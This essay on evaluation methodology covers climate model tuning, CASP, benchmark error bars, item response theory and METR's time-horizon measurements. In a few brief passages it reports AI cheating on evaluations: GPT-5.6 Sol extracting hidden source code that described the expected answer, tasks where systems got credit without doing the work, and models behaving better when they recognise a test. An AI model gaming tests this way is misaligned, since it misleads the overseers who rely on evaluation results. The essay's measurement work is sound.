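A global climate model divides the atmosphere into cells, typically 25 to 300 kilometers wide, and calculates how air, heat and water move between them. Clouds are much smaller than a cell, so modelers represent them with simplified formulas containing numbers that nobody can observe directly at that scale. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) defines tuning as choosing such numbers to reduce the mismatch between a model's output and selected observations.

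The speed at which ice crystals fall is a typical example. If the crystals fall faster, the model has fewer ice clouds, so it absorbs more sunlight and loses more heat to space. Modelers adjust this speed and other cloud parameters until the energy coming in roughly balances the energy going out. Even an error of one watt per square meter changes the average surface temperature by 0.5 to 1.5°C. Clouds cool the planet by about 20 watts per square meter, but scientists know that figure only to within several watts, so physical knowledge alone cannot produce a realistic temperature.

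In 2014, Hourdin and colleagues surveyed 23 modeling centers, and 22 said they adjusted parameters to get properties such as the energy balance at the top of the atmosphere right. For 70% of the centers, this balance was a decisive target. By Worrall's rule, a model's correct average temperature is then no evidence for its general account of the climate, and few people would claim otherwise.

The harder case is the warming of about 1°C since the industrial era began, which many people treat as the main test of a climate model. In the survey, 35% of the centers rated twentieth-century warming as very important or decisive in developing their models, while 30% would not consider it at all. The respondents were groups attending a meeting about tuning, so they may not be typical.

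Even the 30% cannot be sure that the record did not influence their models, because all modelers know roughly how much the Earth has warmed. As Hourdin and colleagues point out, a group can tune a model to this figure by leaving a sensitive parameter alone once the model matches it well, or by replacing a component that seems to produce too little warming. An AI developer who stops making changes once a benchmark score is high enough is tuning to the benchmark in much the same way.

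In *Tuning in to climate models*, the climate modeler Gavin Schmidt (2016) disputes the claim that nearly all models match the record because their makers tuned them precisely to it. In one large collection of models, the simulated warming from 1900 to 1999 ranged from 0.25 to 1.17°C, which is far too wide a range for all of them to have been precisely tuned, though individual groups may still have done it. In *Tuning the climate sensitivity of a global model to match 20th Century*, Mauritsen and Roeckner (2015) of the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology openly adjusted their model's response to carbon dioxide to bring its warming into line with the record.

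### Right answers from compensating errors

A model can reproduce past warming with two errors that cancel. Hourdin and colleagues use a simple approximation for the warming $\Delta T$ under a gradually increasing influence on the climate:

$$\Delta T \approx \frac{F}{\kappa-\lambda}.$$

Here $F$ is the forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases, aerosols and other influences. The term $\kappa$ measures how efficiently the deep ocean takes up heat, and $\lambda$, a negative number, measures how strongly the climate resists warming. The closer $\lambda$ is to zero, the higher the climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming after a doubling of carbon dioxide.

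Suppose two models have the same greenhouse forcing and the same $\kappa$, 0.7. Model A has a $\lambda$ of −1.3 (a sensitivity of about 2.8°C), and model B has a $\lambda$ of −0.8 (about 4.6°C). Model B also assumes stronger cooling from aerosols.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse forcing so far (watts per square meter) | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Aerosol forcing | −1.0 | −1.45 |
| Total forcing | 1.8 | 1.35 |
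| $\kappa-\lambda$ | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Warming so far | 0.9°C | 0.9°C |
| Warming after 3 more watts of greenhouse forcing | 2.4°C | 2.9°C |

The two models give identical temperatures for the past, but their projections differ by half a degree because greenhouse gases increase while the aerosols stay the same. If the aerosols also disappeared, the projections would differ by about a full degree. Holding back the second half of the temperature record might not reveal the error if greenhouse gases and aerosols had increased together throughout the record.

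Jeffrey Kiehl found this pattern in a collection of actual models in 2007. Models with high sensitivity tended to have a smaller total forcing, and those with low sensitivity a larger one, so their simulations of past warming differed less than one would otherwise expect. Hourdin and colleagues think this could mean that some groups had tuned their models to the record, knowingly or not. They add that others have proposed different explanations and that the pattern was less clear in a later generation of models. One also cannot tell from a correlation across models which of them, if any, have compensating errors.

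The American model GFDL CM3 provides more direct evidence. It warmed too little over the twentieth century because its aerosols made clouds cool the planet too strongly. After its developers had finalized the model, they tested whether other parameter values would have done better. The model matched past temperatures better when cloud droplets turned into rain at a smaller size, but that size was smaller than observations of real clouds support.

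Compensating errors can also hide progress. If a group has tuned a model around a faulty component, replacing that component with a better one may make overall results worse until the group retunes the model. Hourdin and colleagues warn that heavy tuning can therefore discourage improvements.

### What climate scientists do about it

Many climate modelling groups keep trends out of their tuning so that they can use them as a test later. Schmidt reports that about half do so, more than the 30% in the survey who would not consider twentieth-century warming at all. Change over time is still a partly independent check on a model tuned to the seasonal cycle or to average conditions. Groups can also test models on prehistoric climates, such as the last ice age, where models with the wrong climate sensitivity may fail even if they match the past century.

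Scientists also test physical processes separately. They can run a single column of the model's atmosphere and compare its clouds with a much more detailed simulation of the same conditions. This gives a range of acceptable values for each parameter, and they stay within that range when they tune the whole model. GFDL CM3 shows why this works, since the parameter values that improved its simulated warming failed a comparison with real clouds.

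When groups disclose how they tuned a model, other people can better judge how much its match with past data counts as evidence. The organizers of the main international comparison had not required groups to document their tuning for the generation of models that the 2014 survey covered. Hourdin and colleagues recommend that each group state its targets, say whether it used twentieth-century warming, and record where it had to push a parameter to its limit. They would also like groups to release several versions of a model that differ only in their tuning. If all the versions match the past but give different forecasts, the match provides little reason to believe one forecast over another.

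The cleanest test of a tuned model is to compare its predictions with measurements made later. *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations* (Simpson, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) compares climate models with observed trends. Even the crude models of the 1970s and 1980s, which nobody could have tuned to measurements from decades later, correctly predicted the rise in global temperature and the faster warming over land and in the Arctic. Other predictions failed. For example, most simulations show the temperature contrast across the tropical Pacific weakening, but it has strengthened.

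A simulation may reproduce an observed trend for the wrong reason. Simpson and colleagues cite a study of Arctic sea ice in which only simulations with too much global warming reproduced the observed loss of ice. Some apparent failures of simulations turned out to be problems with the measurements, which later corrections to the temperature records partly resolved.

### CASP and blind prediction

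Since 1994, biologists have tested predictions of protein shapes against new data every two years, in a competition called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and determining that shape by experiment can take years. Laboratories supply proteins whose structures they have recently determined, or expect to determine soon, but have not published. Competitors receive only the sequence of amino acids and submit their predictions before the structures are public. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results.

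In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 on CASP's scale from 0 to 100, where about 90 is comparable to an experimental result. Its developers had trained it on some 170,000 known structures, and it had tens of millions of adjustable parameters. A model that flexible could have just memorized the known structures, but fewer than a hundred new proteins were enough to show that it had not. One of the assessors, Andrei Lupas, had tried for about ten years to determine the structure of one protein. Nobody knew the answer, so AlphaFold could not have copied it, yet its prediction allowed his group to interpret their existing measurements in half an hour.

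CASP guarantees that the proteins are new, but competitors can still study earlier rounds and build their systems for this kind of problem. The proteins are also those whose structures laboratories chose to study and managed to determine, so good results may not carry over to proteins that are hard to examine. And predicting a protein's final shape correctly is weak evidence that a system represents how the protein folds.

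### What carries over to AI benchmarks

Climate modelers tune few parameters. A diagram in Hourdin and colleagues' paper shows eight for the clouds in one model, and well-established physics governs much of the rest of the model. A large language model has billions of parameters, and there is no comparable theory of what their values should be, so a good fit to the training data is nearly worthless as evidence. The number of parameters matters much less when a model is tested on new items, which is why AlphaFold could pass a convincing test despite its size.

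AI researchers have a great advantage over climate scientists because they can produce new test items. They can write a thousand new math problems in a few months, while climate scientists must wait a year for another year of weather data. To copy CASP fully, AI researchers would have to freeze the system before anyone outside the organizing team sees the items, and keep the developer from changing it during the test. Questions about future events come closest to CASP, because not even the organizers know the answers.

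New items in a familiar style do not solve the problem of compensating errors. In the earlier model of a score as ability plus test-specific skill, a system with 65 points of ability and 5 of test-specific skill scores 70, and so does one with 50 and 20. Their scores differ only on a test where the test-specific skill is useless, just as the two climate models give different results only when greenhouse gases and aerosols stop increasing together. The kind of use-novelty needed therefore depends on the claim. New items are enough for a claim about this kind of item, but a claim about a broader ability needs a new kind of task.

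Testing processes separately is harder with language models, because there is no accepted theory of how they should reason. The best guide may be climate models that are trained with machine learning instead of built from physical equations. Ullrich, Barnes and colleagues (2024) warn in *Recommendations for Comprehensive and Independent Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Earth System Models* that such a model may reproduce past observations without learning the underlying physics. They propose checking it against facts that hold in any climate. For example, rain cannot exceed the water available in the air, and for each degree of warming the water vapor in the atmosphere should increase by about 7% but global rainfall by only 1 to 2%. Similar checks exist for some language-model tasks. The answer to an arithmetic problem should not depend on the names in the story, and a computer can verify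 every step of a formal proof.

Of the practices in climate science, disclosure is the easiest to apply to AI benchmarks. A company could say which benchmarks it used to choose training data or compare versions, which it looked at only once, and how many versions it tried. Readers could then treat results on the benchmarks used for tuning as a sign that the tuning worked, much as they treat a climate model's energy balance. As in climate science, they would have to trust the company's account of which results influenced its decisions.

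Dellsén points out that older data have one advantage over new data. If the data existed before the theory, nobody can suspect that someone invented them to suit it, as they could if the theory came first. Similarly, an old test cannot have been written to favor a new model, but a company that introduces its own test alongside its own model can choose items that the model happens to do well on. In CASP, the laboratories that supply the proteins, the competitors and the assessors have separate roles. Ullrich and colleagues recommend a similar separation for machine-learned climate models, with a trusted independent party running the comparisons.

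## Few test items and thin coverage of a field of tasks

A benchmark that nobody has tuned against can still mislead if it has few items or covers little of its field. Error bars account for the small number of items but not for the thin coverage. Adding Python problems to a programming test shrinks its error bars, even if the test has no problems in any other language.

### The margin of error of a score

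Take again the system that gets 350 of 500 items right. Each item contributes a 1 or a 0 to the score. If the expected score is $S$, each of these results has a variance of $S(1-S)$, and the average of $n$ independent results has a variance $n$ times smaller. Its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a score and the expected score. Since nobody knows $S$, the usual estimate puts the observed score in its place:

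$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\hat{S}(1-\hat{S})}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{500}}\approx 0.0205.$$

A normally distributed quantity lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time. The 95% interval is therefore 70% plus or minus 4 points, or 66% to 74%. If someone kept drawing 500 fresh items and calculating an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the expected score. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many items.

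Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error and the number of items with every score. He also separates two sources of error, because a language model may answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{S})=\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right).$$

Here $x$ is the system's chance of getting an item right, which differs from item to item, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its answers to one item, and $K$ is the number of times it answers each item. If the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two thirds of the variance comes from the randomness of the answers. Asking each item twice then cuts the total variance by a third, and asking six times cuts it by five ninths. Repetition can remove at most two thirds of the variance, and reducing the rest requires more items.

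Miller advises against removing the randomness in a model's answers by lowering the "temperature", a setting that controls how freely the model varies its words. Suppose a model's chances of answering correctly on a set of true/false items are spread evenly between one third and 1. Its expected score is 67%. At temperature zero it always gives its likelier answer, and its expected score rises to 75%, so lowering the temperature changes what is being measured.

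### Related items

The formula for the standard error assumes independent items, but many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or take many tasks from one software project. A system that misunderstands a passage will probably get several questions about it wrong. Ten questions about one passage therefore carry less information than ten questions about ten passages. If items come in groups of $m$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results on two items of the same group, the variance of the score grows by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

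$$\mathrm{deff}=1+(m-1)\rho.$$

Suppose the 500 items are ten questions on each of 50 passages, with $\rho=0.3$. The design effect is 3.7, so the 500 questions give about as much precision as 135 independent ones. The standard error is 1.9 times as large, and the interval widens to between 62% and 78%.

Miller compared the two kinds of standard error on results from Anthropic's models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions on only 588 passages, and its standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 points. MGSM's 2,500 questions are 250 math problems, each in ten languages, and its standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage, the standard error rose by about 10%.

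Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect by drawing many 100-problem tests from GSM-Symbolic, a large pool of variants of school math problems made from templates. Every test had the same mix of difficulty, and the same small math model answered them all.

| Composition of the 100 problems | Standard deviation of the score | Ordinary 95% intervals that contained the true score |
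|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 variant each | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 templates, 2 variants each | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 templates, 5 variants each | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 templates, 10 variants each | 9.2 points | 51% |

The ordinary formula gave intervals of nearly the same width in all four cases, so the error bars did not show the loss of precision.

Templates are an extreme case because they account for about three quarters of the variation in whether the model solves a problem. On SWE-bench Verified, a task's project accounts for only about 3% of the variation in a typical system's results. Choosing 40 tasks from two projects still raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points, so they gave about as much precision as 26 tasks chosen at random.

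Standard corrections for grouping estimate the variation between groups from the test itself, so they become unreliable when there are few groups. Qiu tried one that resamples whole projects. Its 95% intervals contained the full-benchmark score 53% of the time when the 40 tasks came from two projects, and never when the tasks came from one. Qiu then widened the ordinary intervals using the correlation between tasks from the same project, estimated from ten other systems' public results. The widened intervals contained the full-benchmark score about 95% of the time. This correction suits a typical system but may not suit others, because the correlation varied about tenfold between systems.

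### Comparing two systems on the same items

The second system in the running example gets 320 of the 500 items right, six points fewer than the first. If the two had answered different items, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{0.0205^2+0.0215^2}\approx 0.030,$$

and the 95% interval for the first system's lead would run from 0.2 to 11.8 points. Because they answered the same items, a more precise comparison is possible. Suppose the item-by-item results were these:

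| | Second system right | Second system wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First system right** | 280 | 70 |
| **First system wrong** | 40 | 110 |

Only the 110 items on which the systems disagree affect the difference. If $d_i$ is 1 when only the first system is right, −1 when only the second is, and 0 otherwise, the average of the $d_i$ is 0.06 and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{110/500-0.06^2}{500}}\approx 0.021.$$

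The interval narrows to 1.9–10.1 points. It narrows because the same items tend to be hard for both systems (their results have a correlation of 0.51 here), and it wouldn't if the systems found different items hard. This comparison requires both systems' results on each item, which developers often don't publish.

The same reasoning gives the number of items a comparison needs. To detect a difference of $\delta$ in 80% of cases, with a 5% risk of announcing a difference where none exists, a test needs about

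$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(d)}{\delta^2}$$

items. For two systems that disagree on 22% of items, that is about 1,900 items for a difference of three points and 17,000 for a difference of one. With 500 items, the smallest difference that a tester can reliably detect is about six points. Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 items. His worked example arrives at 969 for a three-point difference, although the variances he assumes actually give about 730, and he assumes that the answers involve no randomness.

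When a benchmark is nearly solved, even full task-by-task results may not show which of the leading systems is better. The best two systems on SWE-Bench Pro V2 failed four and six of its 642 tasks. Even if the runner-up failed the same four tasks and two more, the gap could easily be due to chance, because when two equally good systems differ on two tasks, the same system passes both half the time.

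### Very small tests

The interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this approximation fails on small tests. If a system gets all 20 items right, the estimated standard error is zero, and the interval implies that the system will never make a mistake.

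They recommend two alternatives. The first, the Wilson interval, contains every expected score under which the observed score would be unsurprising, judged by the standard error that expected score would produce. The second is a Bayesian interval, which assumes before the test that all expected scores are equally plausible. After the test, their probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters $1+\text{right}$ and $1+\text{wrong}$, where right and wrong are the numbers of right and wrong answers.

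| Result | Normal 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 50% to 90% | 48% to 85% |
| 19 of 20 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 350 of 500 | 66% to 74% | 66% to 74% |

In simulated tests of 100 items, the normal 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and they did worse on smaller tests. When the items were grouped, Miller's correction did not fix the intervals on small tests, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups did. The Bayesian method had an advantage because the simulations drew the true scores evenly from 0 to 100%, as it assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues repeated the simulations with other assumptions, the Bayesian intervals were generally still at least as reliable as the normal ones.

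Small tests are common because good items are expensive to produce. An AIME paper has 15 problems, and MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, has 75 competitions. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, has about 300 problems in 23 categories, some of which have fewer than three problems. One benchmark on understanding contracts has 510 documents and cost about $2 million to label. Large benchmarks have the same problem when scores are reported by topic, because each score is based on fewer items.

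### What a record without failures can show

Safety tests often end with no failures at all, where the normal approximation is useless. The exact calculation is short. If a system fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

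After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. A true rate of 1% would still produce no failures in 300 trials about one time in twenty. One failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

For a system in wide use, 1% may be far too high. Suppose an AI agent never deleted a file without permission in 300 tests, and its users give it a million similar tasks a day. The tests are compatible with 10,000 unauthorized deletions a day. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, and showing it is below one in a million takes about three million. For severe but rare harms, repeating trials soon becomes impractical. Testers can instead use scenarios likely to provoke the harm, which makes a clean record more impressive. But the calculated limit then applies to those scenarios, not to ordinary use.

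The limit also holds only if the trials are independent and the tester notices every failure. If the 300 trials are ten repetitions of 30 scenarios, and the system behaves the same way each time it meets a scenario, there are only 30 independent trials and the limit is 9.5%. If all 300 trials are independent but the tester notices only half the failures, the limit doubles to 2%. If the model recognizes a test and behaves better during it, the limit doesn't apply to its behavior elsewhere, however many trials there are.

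### Items, runs and graders

Many benchmarks ask for essays, advice or computer code that a person or another language model must grade. The score then depends on the choice of grader as well as on the items and the randomness of the answers. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for educational tests in the 1960s and 1970s, provides a way to estimate each source of error separately. A researcher has several graders mark several systems' answers to the same items, works out how much of the variation in scores comes from each source, and then calculates how precise the scores would be under other designs, such as one with more graders or more items.

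Suppose every system answers the same $n_I$ items $n_R$ times, and the same $n_G$ graders mark every answer. The variance of the error in a system's absolute score is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_I^2+\sigma_{SI}^2}{n_I}+\frac{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_{SG}^2}{n_G}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{n_I n_R}.$$

The items differ in difficulty ($\sigma_I$), and some suit one system better than another ($\sigma_{SI}$). Graders differ in leniency ($\sigma_G$) and in which systems' style they prefer ($\sigma_{SG}$). The last term is the randomness between runs. $\sigma_I$ and $\sigma_G$ don't affect a ranking, because hard items and strict graders lower every system's score equally.

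For example, the standard deviations on a 100-point scale might be 30 for item difficulty, 20 for the match between system and item, 4 for leniency, 3 for graders' preferences and 25 for runs.

| Design, with one run per item | Error in the absolute score | Error that affects the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 100 items, 1 grader | 6.7 points | 4.4 points |
| 400 items, 1 grader | 5.5 points | 3.4 points |
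| 100 items, 4 graders | 5.0 points | 3.5 points |

Adding three graders here reduces the error in the absolute score more than adding 300 items does. With a single grader, that error stays at five points or more, however many items are added. The usual error bar leaves out both grader terms, so a benchmark judged by a single language model can look much more precise than it is.

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance with a similar aim, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It proposes analyzing benchmark results with generalized linear mixed models, which are regression models that treat some effects, such as the difficulty of each item, as random draws from a population. Unlike a plain average, these models divide the variance among its sources and estimate how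 hard each item is.

According to Executive Gov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, the guidance also separates accuracy on a benchmark from other measures of performance that evaluators tend to confuse with it. The distinction affects the standard error. If a claim concerns only these 500 items, the choice of items adds no error. Under Miller's assumption that the chances of a correct answer are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, having the model answer each item ten times then reduces the standard error from 1.8 points to 0.6. If the claim concerns all items of this kind, the standard error falls only from 2.2 points to 1.4, and further repetition cannot bring it below 1.3.

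### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Item response theory, the standard method behind many large educational tests, estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each item from the same table of right and wrong answers. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, a system of ability $\theta$ gets an item of difficulty $\beta$ right with probability

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}.$$

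When all systems answer the same items, this model ranks them in the same order as their plain scores. It is more useful when they answer different items. Suppose one system gets 60% on items of difficulty 1 and another gets 70% on items of difficulty −1. Their estimated abilities are about 1.4 and −0.2, so the first system is stronger despite its lower score. This comparison requires both sets of difficulties to be on the same scale, which means they must be linked.

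Testers can also use the model to choose which items to ask. *Efficiency*, a chapter of Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook on the design of AI tests, explains that an answer provides $P(1-P)$ of information about ability, where $P$ is the system's chance of answering correctly. This is largest, at 0.25, when the chance is 50%, and only about 0.01 when it is 99%. The standard error of the ability estimate is one over the square root of the total information. To reduce it to 0.3, a tester needs 45 items that the system gets right half the time, 124 that it gets right 90% of the time, or more than 1,100 that it gets right 99% of the time. A nearly solved benchmark can therefore give a very imprecise estimate of ability even when its percentage score is very precise.

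Adaptive tests choose each new item to match the current estimate of the system's ability and stop when the estimate is precise enough. The testers must already know how difficult the items are, so somebody has to run the items on other systems first. The simplest model also assumes that a single ability explains the answers. A system trained mainly on law may solve hard legal questions and fail easy chemistry questions, and a single estimate would then be wrong for both subjects.

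Checking for such problems requires the systems' answers to individual items. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* that developers should publish these routinely. For example, if strong systems fail an item more often than weak ones do, its answer key may be wrong. Educational test makers look for such items in trials before they use a test, whereas users of AI benchmarks often see only the average score.

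### Shortened benchmarks

Running a full set of benchmarks can be expensive. According to Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) in *tinyBenchmarks*, testing one model on HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, takes more than 4,000 hours of graphics-processor time or over $10,000 in fees. They estimated models' scores on all of MMLU from 100 selected items, less than 1% of the total, with an average error of under two percentage points.

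For a model that scores 70%, a random sample of 100 items would have an average error of about 3.7 points, and it would take about 330 random items to match the selected items' average error of two points. Careful selection cut the number of items needed by around two thirds. Most of the remaining saving came from accepting a larger error than the full 14,042 items would give. A two-point average error is small enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to rank models with similar scores.

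In a study cited by the Stanford chapter, Truong and colleagues chose test items adaptively. This let them reach decisions about as accurate as those from the full evaluation while using only 50 questions per benchmark and 0.1% of the usual number of queries.

These methods use earlier systems' answers to find which items go together. One method selects items where a right answer implies right answers on a group of others, so that a few items can represent the rest. Polo and colleagues warn that such patterns can be accidental, and that the method can be unreliable for a model specialized in one subject, because its answers don't follow the pattern of the general models used to select the items.

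A system better than all earlier ones causes a similar difficulty. Suppose that every previous system failed the same 100 of 500 items. Past results then don't show which of those 100 are only slightly too hard, and a new system may solve 60 of them or none. Guanhua Zhang, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt compared many of these methods in 2025 and found that they work best for systems similar to those already tested. For systems more accurate than any seen before, none of the methods consistently beat the simple average over a random sample. Shortened benchmarks are therefore safest for routine work, such as checking successive versions of one model, and least reliable for a new leading model.

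### When the items come from a small part of the field

All these methods estimate how a system would do on more items like the ones in the test. They don't estimate how it would do on kinds of task the test doesn't cover. Suppose a system's expected score varies between kinds of programming work with a standard deviation of 15 points, and a benchmark covers four kinds. As more items of each kind were added, an ordinary error bar would shrink toward zero, but the system's average over those four kinds would still typically differ from its average over all kinds by $15/\sqrt{4}=7.5$ points.

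That calculation is optimistic because it treats the four kinds as a random selection. Designers usually choose tasks that are easy to collect and that a computer can grade. If systems do better on such tasks than on others, the benchmark consistently overstates their performance across the field, and the size of this error can't be estimated from the benchmark's own results. The ranking is less affected if all systems do worse on the missing tasks by about the same amount, but checking this requires testing them on some of those tasks.

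### How METR measures time horizons

Both problems matter for METR's time horizon, a widely quoted measure. An AI system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it would succeed half the time, where length is how long a human expert needs for the task. It does not describe how long the system itself works, and AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

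As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organization pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It runs each AI system six times on every task and then fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve can be written as

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-b(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}},$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ the 50% time horizon and $b$ how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. This is the Rasch model with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty. If $h$ is five hours and $b$ is 0.6, the system succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about one hour, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about a minute and a half. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because that would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate.

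Repeated runs help less than one might expect, because much of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the suite. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, for example, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

In January 2026 METR revised the suite. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because a description was confusing or a system could get credit without doing the work. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the results, with 95% intervals in brackets here:

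| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks that METR timed people on | 6 | 5 |
| Horizon of GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 minutes (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Horizon of GPT-5 | 2.3 hours (1.1 to 4.7) | 3.6 hours (2.0 to 8.0) |
| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours (1.8 to 21.1) | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12.2) |
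| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |

The additional long tasks narrowed the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 considerably, though its upper end is still more than four times its lower end. METR calculates the intervals by resampling groups of related tasks, single tasks and runs. The intervals therefore account for clustering but not for errors in the human times, which are estimates for 26 of the 31 long tasks.

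The revision raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55%, although the model had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and says the process showed how important it is to define which tasks the suite should represent. The broad trend is much more certain than any single figure, because the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 are far apart.

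### The upper limit of the suite

The suite is weakest at the long task lengths where the newest systems are measured. An essay titled *How to game the METR plot* notes that the older suite had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models, and that most of them were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises. Success on one or two more would have raised a model's horizon noticeably, and developers were openly training for both skills. The essay warns that the trend may not hold for other work, because the suite covers the kind of work companies are investing in most. It does not accuse developers of aiming at METR's results.

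The problem grew as models improved. By February 2026, even the enlarged suite was nearly saturated, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the rate measured since 2023. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that the suite has few very long tasks, that the human completion times for many of these are guesses, and that strong systems are hard to tell apart when they solve almost every task. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

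Cheating made the next measurement even harder. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts, and a 95% interval computed by resampling tasks does not include that uncertainty either.

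The time horizon may also be an uneven unit of measurement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks with item response theory and a flexible curve instead of METR's straight line. The flexible curve predicted held-out results better. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This unevenness does not affect the ranking of systems much, but it makes a steady doubling time harder to interpret as steady progress in ability.

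### From METR's tasks to other work

Better statistics would not extend METR's results beyond the fields its tasks come from, mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a computer can check, whereas most jobs involve other people, unstated background knowledge and vaguer goals. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a system can do a professional's daily work. It found similar exponential trends in other fields but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. AI agents also did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged the overall quality of their work instead of using automatic tests.

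In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) tries to measure the gap by comparing horizons at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on AI use in their own research. The benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. However, these horizons are extrapolated from models' scores on a general index of benchmarks rather than measured directly by METR, so the ratios reflect possible extrapolation errors as well as the difference between test tasks and real ones. The companies may also define success and task length differently from METR. The comparison gives good reason not to read an extrapolated horizon as a forecast of office work, but it is weak evidence of how large the difference is.

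METR's latest update, from November 20, 2026, begins to address both the shortage of long tasks and the narrow coverage. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) states that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results support METR's warning that success on automatically graded tasks may not carry over to work that requires judgment. But they come from only a few kinds of task, and the evaluations were judged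 useful or not by one organization's staff, so the choice of graders is again a source of error.

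## Tests that change over time

METR's revision of its task suite raised GPT-5's measured time horizon, though the model had not changed. Anyone who compared the new figure with another model's old one would have mistaken part of the revision's effect for a difference between the models. Climate scientists call a temperature record homogeneous if its variations come only from the weather and climate, not from changes in the thermometer or its location. Similarly, a series of benchmark scores is homogeneous if its changes come only from the systems being tested.

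### What can change besides the system

New versions of a benchmark often change the items and the grading together. For example, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, which sells a coding agent, has larger tasks and 43% more "blocking criteria" than the old version. A solution that fails a blocking criterion scores zero. Cognition published scores on both versions for eight systems, each at its best reasoning setting.

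| System | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
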